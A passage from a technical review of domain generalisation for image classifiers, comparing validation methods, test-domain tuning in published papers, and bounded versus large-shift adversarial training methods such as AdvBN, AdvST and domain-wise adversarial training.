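One possible reason is that each leave-one-domain-out model trains on fewer domains than the final model. On the two data sets used to design the rule, pooled validation was already within 0.94 points of the best combination on average, which left little room for improvement. But Zaveri varied settings such as the learning rate and dropout, which probably affect source and target accuracy in similar ways. The size of an adversarial shift can affect them in opposite ways, so pooled validation is probably less reliable for choosing it.

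### Validation with artificial shifts

Efthymiadis and colleagues use altered source images to choose settings for a single source domain. They divide 76 image transformations into ten groups and apply one random transformation from each group to every validation image, which gives a fixed set ten times the original size. They then select the model with the highest accuracy on this set.

Model selection using altered source images was tested on seven combinations of data set and network, with several training methods and learning rates to choose from. On average, the selected models reached over 98% of the accuracy of models chosen on the test data, a relative improvement of 15.4% over ordinary source validation. Among methods from earlier papers, accuracy on unaltered source images had a weak negative correlation with accuracy in new domains. Choosing by the altered images instead raised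 test accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 on a smaller version of DomainNet.

The benefit was smaller for individual settings, at 1.0 point for the learning rate and 2.3 points for the weight of an extra loss on edge drawings, added to improve generalisation. That weight is closer in purpose to a penalty weight or step count than the learning rate is. Artificial shifts could plausibly help choose a penalty weight or step count too, but the experiments did not use them to set the size of an adversarial shift.

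A model may be tested on the same changes it trained on. This is probably why scores on the altered images overestimated the performance of a method called ACVC, which trains with some of the same transformations. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore propose training with half of the groups and validating with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. The final model trains with all the groups at the chosen settings.

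AdvST would need this precaution because it also trains on standard transformations. Even with separate groups, the validation set is useful only if its transformations have something in common with the real target. Zaveri also mentions a method by Lu and colleagues that builds validation data with Mixup, but does not test it.

### Which methods used the test domains

Papers often describe hyperparameter selection too briefly to rule out the use of target data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) criticises three earlier papers for tuning hyperparameters after looking at the unseen target domain. It calls their procedure "leave-one-domain-out validation", but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the same name for a procedure that uses only source domains. A paper that reports leave-one-domain-out validation may therefore have used either procedure.

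Several of the methods in this field reveal at least part of how their authors chose the size of the shift.

| Method | Setting that affects the shift | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty method of Volpi and colleagues | Penalty weight γ | An ensemble over seven values, with no target labels |
| AdvBN | Number of steps and ε | A search that probably used the test sets |
| AdvST | Penalty weight, step length, number of steps | No specific tuning, by their account |
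| DDAIG | Maximum pixel change λ | The best value for each target in the main digit results |
| Rejection of extreme augmentations | Reward weight λ | Held-out source images |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet would have favoured fewer than AdvBN's six steps, so the researchers probably chose that number using the ImageNet variants that also serve as test sets. For street scenes, they chose the pixel-level baseline's perturbation size by grid search and reported its best results, so that baseline may also have benefited from tuning on test data.

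Zheng and colleagues say they did not specifically tune AdvST because it is robust to its settings. But its step length is 0.2 on digits, 1 on DomainNet and 5 on PACS, and the weight of a term that discourages overconfidence ranges from 0.01 on OfficeHome to 10 on digits. The paper does not explain how these values were chosen for each data set. Its sensitivity test measures accuracy in the target domains, so it shows how much a bad choice of $\lambda$ would lower accuracy, but not how to avoid one.

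The sweeps give a rough idea of how much tuning on the test domains could inflate a result. Varying the strength of the shift changes AdvBN's scores by about one point and AdvST's by up to two, and DDAIG's average falls by about one point when it uses a single $\lambda$ for all targets. An advantage of that size is too small to explain AdvST's large lead over RandAugment on digits, but it could easily explain AdvST's very small lead over ACVC on DomainNet.

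## How the results compare with bounded adversarial training

A gain over ordinary training doesn't show that large shifts were necessary, because bounded training on small pixel changes might have produced the same gain. In experiments, bounded training helps with some corruptions, does little for new visual styles, and can make a model depend more on backgrounds. Methods with larger shifts beat it on some test sets and lose to it on others. AdvBN's lead over pixel-level training on ImageNet-C shrank from 16.4 points to 1.0 once the two methods had similar setups.

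### Small pixel changes and new domains

Bounded training has a simple theoretical justification. Suppose we could turn the source domain into the target domain by moving every image by at most $\epsilon$. The adversary could then have produced every target image, so the average loss in the target domain can't exceed the worst-case loss that training minimises.

*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021), by Yi and colleagues, develops a theory along these lines and tests it on corrupted photographs. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-34 on adversarial examples, fine-tuned it, and measured its accuracy on CIFAR10-C. With every fine-tuning method they tried, the adversarially pretrained network was more accurate than one with ordinary pretraining or none. Adversarial fine-tuning worked better with the maximum norm than with the Euclidean norm.

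The argument does not cover distant targets such as sketches, which lie outside any small ball.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested bounded training on targets of this kind. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with equal weight on clean images and images altered by five PGD steps within a radius of 2 on the 0–255 scale. They chose the final models using source images only. The last column of the table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy in the target domain under AutoAttack. Ordinary networks scored between 0% and 0.3% under the same attack.

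| Data set | Source, ordinary | Source, adversarial | Target, ordinary | Target, adversarial | Target, adversarial, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7 | 92.8 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 77.1 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 84.3 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 86.7 | 71.6 | 44.1 | 27.5 | 4.0 |

Bounded training lowered target accuracy on every data set, by 5 to 17 points. On all but PACS, source accuracy fell by nearly as much, so most of that loss looks like the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, rather than a special weakness in new domains. Robustness to attacks carried over to the target domains, though hardly at all on Terra Incognita. TRADES, a defence that penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack, gave more robustness than PGD training but lower target accuracy on three of the four data sets.

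Earlier research on transfer learning found that adversarially trained networks are better starting points for new tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues point out that transfer learning allows fine-tuning on the target, which domain generalisation forbids. This difference can't explain the result from Yi and colleagues, who tested on corruptions after fine-tuning. The type of shift is a more likely explanation for their result.

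Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, found a much smaller effect with a ResNet-18. They compared ordinary and bounded training twice, once with the same fixed settings for both and once after a random search over settings. Their data sets included NICO, which has photographs of objects in different contexts, such as cats on grass.

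| Data set | Ordinary, fixed settings | Bounded, fixed settings | Ordinary, tuned | Bounded, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.7 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| OfficeHome | 59.6 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| VLCS | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| NICO | 70.7 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 69.7 |

The gain on PACS disappears after tuning. Bounded training helps on VLCS and hurts on NICO in both comparisons, although the NICO results vary by about two points between runs.

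These losses may be so much smaller than those of Alhamoud and colleagues because the perturbations were smaller. The appendix to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* gives a radius of 0.1 for these data sets but not the norm used for per-image attacks. The paper's own methods use a Euclidean ball. If the per-image attacks do too, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes a typical value in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The perturbations of Alhamoud and colleagues could be about 30 times as long. If the attacks use the maximum norm instead, the radius would be more than twelve times theirs, and it would be hard to explain why accuracy barely changed.

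When Wang and colleagues increased the size of the per-image perturbations on NICO, accuracy fell sharply. Enlarging the pixel ball is therefore not a substitute for the structured shifts described earlier.

### When bounded training increases reliance on backgrounds

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish two types of distribution shift in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In a diversity shift, an irrelevant feature takes values absent from the training data, as when a model trained on cartoons is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, the feature takes values seen in training, but its relationship with the label changes. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a test set with cows on sand has a correlation shift.

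They argue that per-image adversarial training helps only when diversity shift dominates. In their experiments, it gained 0.5 points on PACS and nothing on Terra Incognita, which they class as diversity shifts. It lost 0.6 points on Colored MNIST and 1.6 on NICO, which they class as correlation shifts. These results fit their argument, but the differences are small, and Alhamoud and colleagues found large losses on PACS and Terra Incognita with stronger adversarial training.

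*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, gives a mathematical reason why bounded training can do harm under correlation shift. The paper analyses linear regression with core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. An ordinary model with enough data uses only the core features.

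Suppose the model has weights $w$ and the attacker may change the input by $\epsilon$ in the $p$-norm. The attacker can then move the prediction by $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For Gaussian data, the adversarial loss is

$$(1-c^2)\,\sigma_w^2+\big(c\,\sigma_w+\epsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error. Training therefore has a reason to shrink $\|w\|_q$ as well as the error, and using spurious features can help with that.

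Suppose there is one core feature and a spurious feature that nearly always equals it. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it between the two, and both options predict about equally well in the source domain. The last row of the table multiplies the spurious feature by 3, so it needs only a third of the weight.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Effect of an attack in the 1-norm | Effect in the Euclidean norm | Effect in the maximum norm |
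|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1ε | 1ε | 1ε |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | 1ε |
| (0, 0.33), spurious feature three times larger | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

With the first two norms, splitting the weight forces the attacker to spread a limited budget over more features. With the maximum norm, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Training under that norm encourages the model to rely on the spurious feature only if that feature has a larger scale than the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

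The same mechanism can also help. In the earlier toy regression problem, with a noisy feature $x_1$ and a precise feature $x_2$, an ordinary model gives them weights of 0.083 and 0.833 if every variable is Gaussian. The best weights against a Euclidean attack of size 0.5 on each example are about 0.175 and 0.602, so adversarial training moves weight from the precise feature to the noisy one. Whether this helps depends on which feature shifts in the target domain.

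| Target domain | Error of ordinary model | Error after bounded training |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| $x_2$ shifts by 3 | 6.33 | 3.38 |
| $x_1$ shifts by 3 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Spreading the weight across both features protects the model when ordinary training would rely on the feature that later shifts, but exposes it to the shift when ordinary training would rely on the stable feature. Training with a norm ball treats both cases the same way because it lets the adversary alter both features.

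Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five attack sizes for each norm. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so they compared how far each model's accuracy fell from ImageNet to a new test set. On ImageNet-C, accuracy stayed roughly proportional to ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, adversarially trained models lost proportionally more accuracy. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so this result alone doesn't show that backgrounds caused the larger drop.

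ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The fall in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model depends on the background. Nine of the ten models trained with the Euclidean norm had a larger fall than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained with the maximum norm did. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean radius of 5 fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

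In Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a final linear layer. All ten Euclidean models had a larger gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary training produced, as did six of the ten maximum-norm models. The evidence against Euclidean training is therefore strong, at least for correlation shift, but the maximum-norm result is close to what chance would produce.

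### One perturbation for a whole domain

A bounded adversary can also use the same perturbation on many images. Xin and colleagues' domain-wise adversarial training (DAT) keeps one perturbation per source domain, updates it with one gradient step per batch, and projects it back into a Euclidean ball.

For a small radius, the difference from per-image training is easy to write down. Per-image training adds the first of these penalties to the ordinary loss, and DAT adds the second for each domain:

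$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\big\|$$

For example, suppose two images have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Their average length is about 3.16, but their average is $(0,1)$, which has length 1, because the first entries have opposite signs and cancel. DAT therefore penalises only sensitivities that images in a domain share, such as a response to green grass. AdvBN benefits from the same kind of cancellation because it applies one shift to a whole batch.

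Xin and colleagues also connect DAT with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that did well on Colored MNIST when researchers tuned it on the test domain. The practical version of IRM multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor and penalises the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that factor. For networks made of linear pieces, this penalty is the square of an average that resembles DAT's, except that it weights each image's gradient by the image itself and adds a term for the network's constants. Because of the weights, either average can be zero when the other is not. The connection is a good motivation for DAT, but it doesn't prove that DAT learns what IRM aims to learn.

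In experiments with several source domains, DAT raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 58.5% to 68.4%. It gained only 0.5 points on NICO and PACS and 0.1 on Terra Incognita. The Colored MNIST baselines match the results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained by choosing settings on the test domain, so the large gain may not be achievable without target data. Training with a single perturbation shared by all source domains reached only 58.7% on Colored MNIST and 69.1% on NICO, so DAT's advantage depends on domain labels.

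On NICO, DAT's shared pixel perturbations also helped only when they were small. Ordinary training scored 72.1%, while DAT's best score was 72.6% with radii between 0.01 and 0.1, 71.2% with radii between 0.1 and 1, and 67.9% with radii between 1 and 10.

Wang and colleagues propose two related methods. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) gives every image in domain $e$ the same weighted sum of $k$ perturbations:

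$$\delta^e=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i^e\,\delta_i^e,\qquad \alpha_i^e\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i^e=1,\quad \|\delta_i^e\|\le\epsilon$$

The other method, LDAT, represents each domain's perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, which limits the perturbation to simple patterns such as stripes and repeated blocks.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
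| Ordinary | 81.7 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 28.1 |
| Per-image adversarial | 81.5 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 29.1 |
| MAT | 82.3 | 64.5 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| LDAT | 82.6 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 52.5 |

MAT's average over the five data sets is 8.3 points above ordinary training, but Colored MNIST accounts for about 7.5 of those points. Over the other four data sets, the average gain is 1.0 point for MAT and 0.4 for LDAT. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST using the test domain, and MAT's score on that data set varied by about eight points between runs.

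The search over settings for Colored MNIST also allowed much larger perturbations. The appendix to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* gives a range of 0.1 to 100 for the radius in MAT and LDAT. Two colour images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than about 48 in Euclidean length, so a radius of 100 imposes no limit. The paper doesn't report which radius the search chose, so the biggest gain in this group of "bounded" methods may come from shifts that were not small.

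The number of perturbations in MAT also probably doesn't matter in the way Wang and colleagues suggest. A weighted average of points in a ball is also in the ball, so MAT's adversary can reach the same perturbations as an adversary with a single one per domain. Increasing $k$ mainly slows the search, because with equal weights one update moves the average only $1/k$ as far as it would move a single perturbation. This could explain why MAT's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 23.4% with $k=1000$, close to that of ordinary training.

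A 28 by 28 matrix can't have a rank above 28, so LDAT with a nominal rank of 200 can already produce every pattern it can produce with 1000. Yet accuracy fell from 24.9% to 10.3% between those settings, so something other than the simplicity of the pattern must have caused the fall.

Wang and colleagues support their methods with a theorem about a linear classifier that can use a core feature and a background feature of size $\beta$. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the background rises steadily as the background predicts the label better. Under a certain condition, a shared perturbation $\delta$ stops that steady rise. But the condition can hold only if $\delta$ points against the label and is at least about 80% as large as $\beta$, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the ratio between them as close to zero. Even if the bound stops rising, that doesn't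 prove the classifier relies less on the background. The experiments are therefore better evidence for these methods than the theorem.

### Small balls against distance penalties

Xin and colleagues also ran bounded training and two penalty methods under the same DomainBed procedure, so the results are directly comparable. Sinha and colleagues designed one of the penalty methods for certified robustness, and Volpi and colleagues designed the other for new domains.

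| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Per-image, small ball | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Penalty, Sinha and colleagues | 57.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 26.1 |
| Penalty, Volpi and colleagues | 56.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 41.2 |
| DAT | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

On every data set, bounded training matches or beats both methods that replace the ball with a penalty, and both of those methods do worse than ordinary training. The fall to 26.1% on Terra Incognita is so large that poor settings may be partly responsible, and the method of Volpi and colleagues was designed for a single source domain.

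The order changes when there is only one source domain. Xin and colleagues trained DAT on MNIST and took their baseline from Qiao and colleagues, who had also tested the penalty method of Volpi and colleagues and their own method, M-ADA. Average accuracy over the four other digit collections was 49.3% for ordinary training, 52.1% for DAT, 54.6% for the penalty method and 59.5% for M-ADA. DAT beat the penalty method on USPS, the collection most like MNIST, by 81.3% to 77.3%. These results are consistent with small shifts preparing a model for nearby domains and larger shifts preparing it for distant ones.

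DAT did not help much on harder single-source tests. It gained 0.1 points on PACS, 0.2 on Colored MNIST, 0.8 on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on NICO, and every gain was smaller than the variation between ordinary training runs.

### AdvBN against pixel-level training

The two versions of the AdvBN paper compare AdvBN with different models trained on pixel-level attacks. In 2020, Shu and colleagues compared it with a public ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with PGD attacks on ImageNet. The AdvBN model started from an ordinary pretrained network and also used AutoAugment.

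| Training, 2020 version | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-Instagram accuracy | Stylized ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 7.4 |
| Pixel-level PGD | 62.4 | 85.0 | 49.0 | 12.5 |
| AdvBN with AutoAugment | 76.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 14.1 |

The pixel-level model does worse than the ordinarily trained model on ImageNet-C, but it already scores nearly 14 points lower on unaltered images. Despite that loss, it does much better on Stylized ImageNet. Alhamoud and colleagues mention earlier findings that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which would help there because the dataset replaces the images' original textures.

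In the published version, the pixel-level model was also a fine-tuned network with auxiliary batch normalisation layers, and AdvBN's main results no longer included AutoAugment.

| Training, published version | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | Stylized ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Pixel-level, fine-tuned | 76.6 | 73.7 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
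| AdvBN, main layers | 77.0 | 72.7 | 26.4 | 9.0 |
| AdvBN, auxiliary layers | – | 72.4 | 27.9 | 11.9 |

The original gap on ImageNet-C was 16.4 points. The new pixel-level setup lowers that model's error from 85.0 to 73.7, which closes 11.3 points of the gap. Removing AutoAugment from AdvBN closes another 4.1. This leaves only 1.0 point for the difference between shifting pixels and shifting feature statistics.

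AdvBN's advantage on the two style tests depends on which layers process the new images. With the main layers, it leads by 1.1 points on sketches and trails by 0.1 points on stylised images. The larger leads of 2.6 and 2.8 points require the auxiliary layers, which in turn require labelled target images.

The later comparison is fairer, but it may have changed the pixel-level model in more than one way. The first pixel-level model lost a lot of ordinary accuracy, as strongly robust networks usually do, while the second gained half a point, so the second may have learned to resist only weak attacks. The researchers would have to vary the attack size, the fine-tuning and the auxiliary layers separately to find out which change mattered.

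AdvBN didn't outperform pixel-level training in every street-scene comparison. When models were trained on SYNTHIA's city in spring and tested on its highway in fog, pixel-level training scored 28.0 and AdvBN 26.6. The spring city is also the source domain where the penalty method of Volpi and colleagues did worse than ordinary training.

AdvBN also helped substantially in a separate segmentation test, which had no pixel-level baseline. Shu and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested it on images from the computer game GTA5. AdvBN raised mean intersection over union on GTA5 from 30.6 to 38.8, while the score on Cityscapes fell slightly, from 72.0 to 71.5. A well-tuned pixel-level model might also have achieved some of that gain.

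### Adversarial and random shifts

Shu and colleagues also compared AdvBN with several methods that don't use an adversary to choose their changes. One of these, MoEx, replaces the feature statistics of one training image with those of another, so it alters the same quantities as AdvBN without searching for harmful values. The AdvBN results in the table come from applying it at its main layers, except for the last figure in the row that combines it with AutoAugment.

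| Training | Adversary | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-Instagram accuracy | Stylized ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 76.7 | 67.2 | 7.4 |
| MoEx | No | 74.8 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| AutoAugment | No | 72.1 | 70.1 | 8.2 |
| AugMix | No | 68.4 | 70.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvBN | Yes | 72.7 | 69.5 | 9.0 |
| AdvBN with AutoAugment | Yes | 68.6 | 71.1 | 14.1 |

On its own, AdvBN does slightly worse than AutoAugment on corrupted and filtered images and slightly better on stylised ones. Adding AdvBN to AutoAugment improves all three results, which is good evidence that the network learns something from the feature shifts that it does not learn from the standard transformations. But AugMix alone has about the same error on ImageNet-C as AdvBN and AutoAugment combined.

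The comparison with MoEx comes closest to testing the adversary itself. AdvBN has lower error on ImageNet-C and higher accuracy on stylised images, while MoEx is slightly ahead on filtered photographs. But the methods differ in other ways too. MoEx takes its statistics from real ImageNet photographs, so its shifts stay within the source domain, while AdvBN's can go well beyond it. The MoEx network also trained for 300 passes through the data with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another.

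None of these experiments applies random shifts of the same size as AdvBN's. An easy control would be to draw each channel's multiplier at random from the seven values that AdvBN's search can reach, then train with the same losses and auxiliary layers. If this matched AdvBN's results, the gradient steps would be unnecessary, and each training update would take far less time.

A rough calculation suggests that the search should matter more when the adversary controls more numbers. Suppose the adversary controls $n$ numbers and can move each by $a$, and the loss has a slope of size $g$ in each. Moving them all in the harmful direction raises the loss by about $nag$. Moving them in random directions typically changes the loss by only $\sqrt{n}\,ag$, and lowers it half the time. The search is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective, which is about 388 for the 150,528 values in an ordinary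 ImageNet picture, 23 for AdvBN's 512 multipliers, and 3 for ten transformation parameters.

The calculation assumes the loss is linear, so it is unreliable for large shifts, but it fits the available results. Small random pixel noise hardly affects a classifier that PGD fools completely. Random choices among a handful of image transformations come much closer to matching an adversarial search. In Volpi and Murino's digit experiments, random sequences produced more than half the gain that evolutionary search did. A larger effect on the loss also doesn't guarantee better training.

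### Protection against small pixel attacks

Bounded training can give some protection against large feature shifts. In 2020, Shu and colleagues tested several networks on images decoded from AdvBN-shifted VGG-19 features. The pixel-level PGD model classified 15.4% of them correctly, compared with 6.3% for AdvBN with AutoAugment and 1.6% for ordinary training. Both adversarially trained models scored about 55% on images that had passed through the same encoder and decoder without a shift, so the decoder doesn't explain the difference. A network trained on photographs in the styles of random paintings also beat AdvBN, at 10.9%.

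The result was different for shifts computed from ResNet-50 features, where AdvBN scored 2.9% and the PGD model 1.0%. The fine-tuned pixel-level model from the published version reached only 2.0% on the VGG-19 images, which fits the suspicion that it was much less robust than the earlier PGD model.

Shu and colleagues did not test AdvBN against small pixel attacks, and it would probably not withstand them. AdvBN freezes the network's early layers after ordinary training, so an attacker can still use every weakness in those layers. It also trains the later layers on shifts that rescale whole channels, whereas a pixel attack can raise a channel's values in one part of the image and lower them in another. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, ordinary ResNet-50s classified at most 1.6% of source images correctly under AutoAttack, and AdvBN does little that would obviously raise that figure.

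Large-shift training could even make small attacks easier. Moayeri and colleagues added a slight red or green tint to CIFAR10 images as a clue to the class. The more reliable they made this clue, the more accurate the network was under attack on images with the same tints. The difference in accuracy between networks trained with the strongest and weakest clues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A network that has learned to ignore colour can't use such a clue, so the training that helps it recognise sketches may also remove a source of resistance to attacks.
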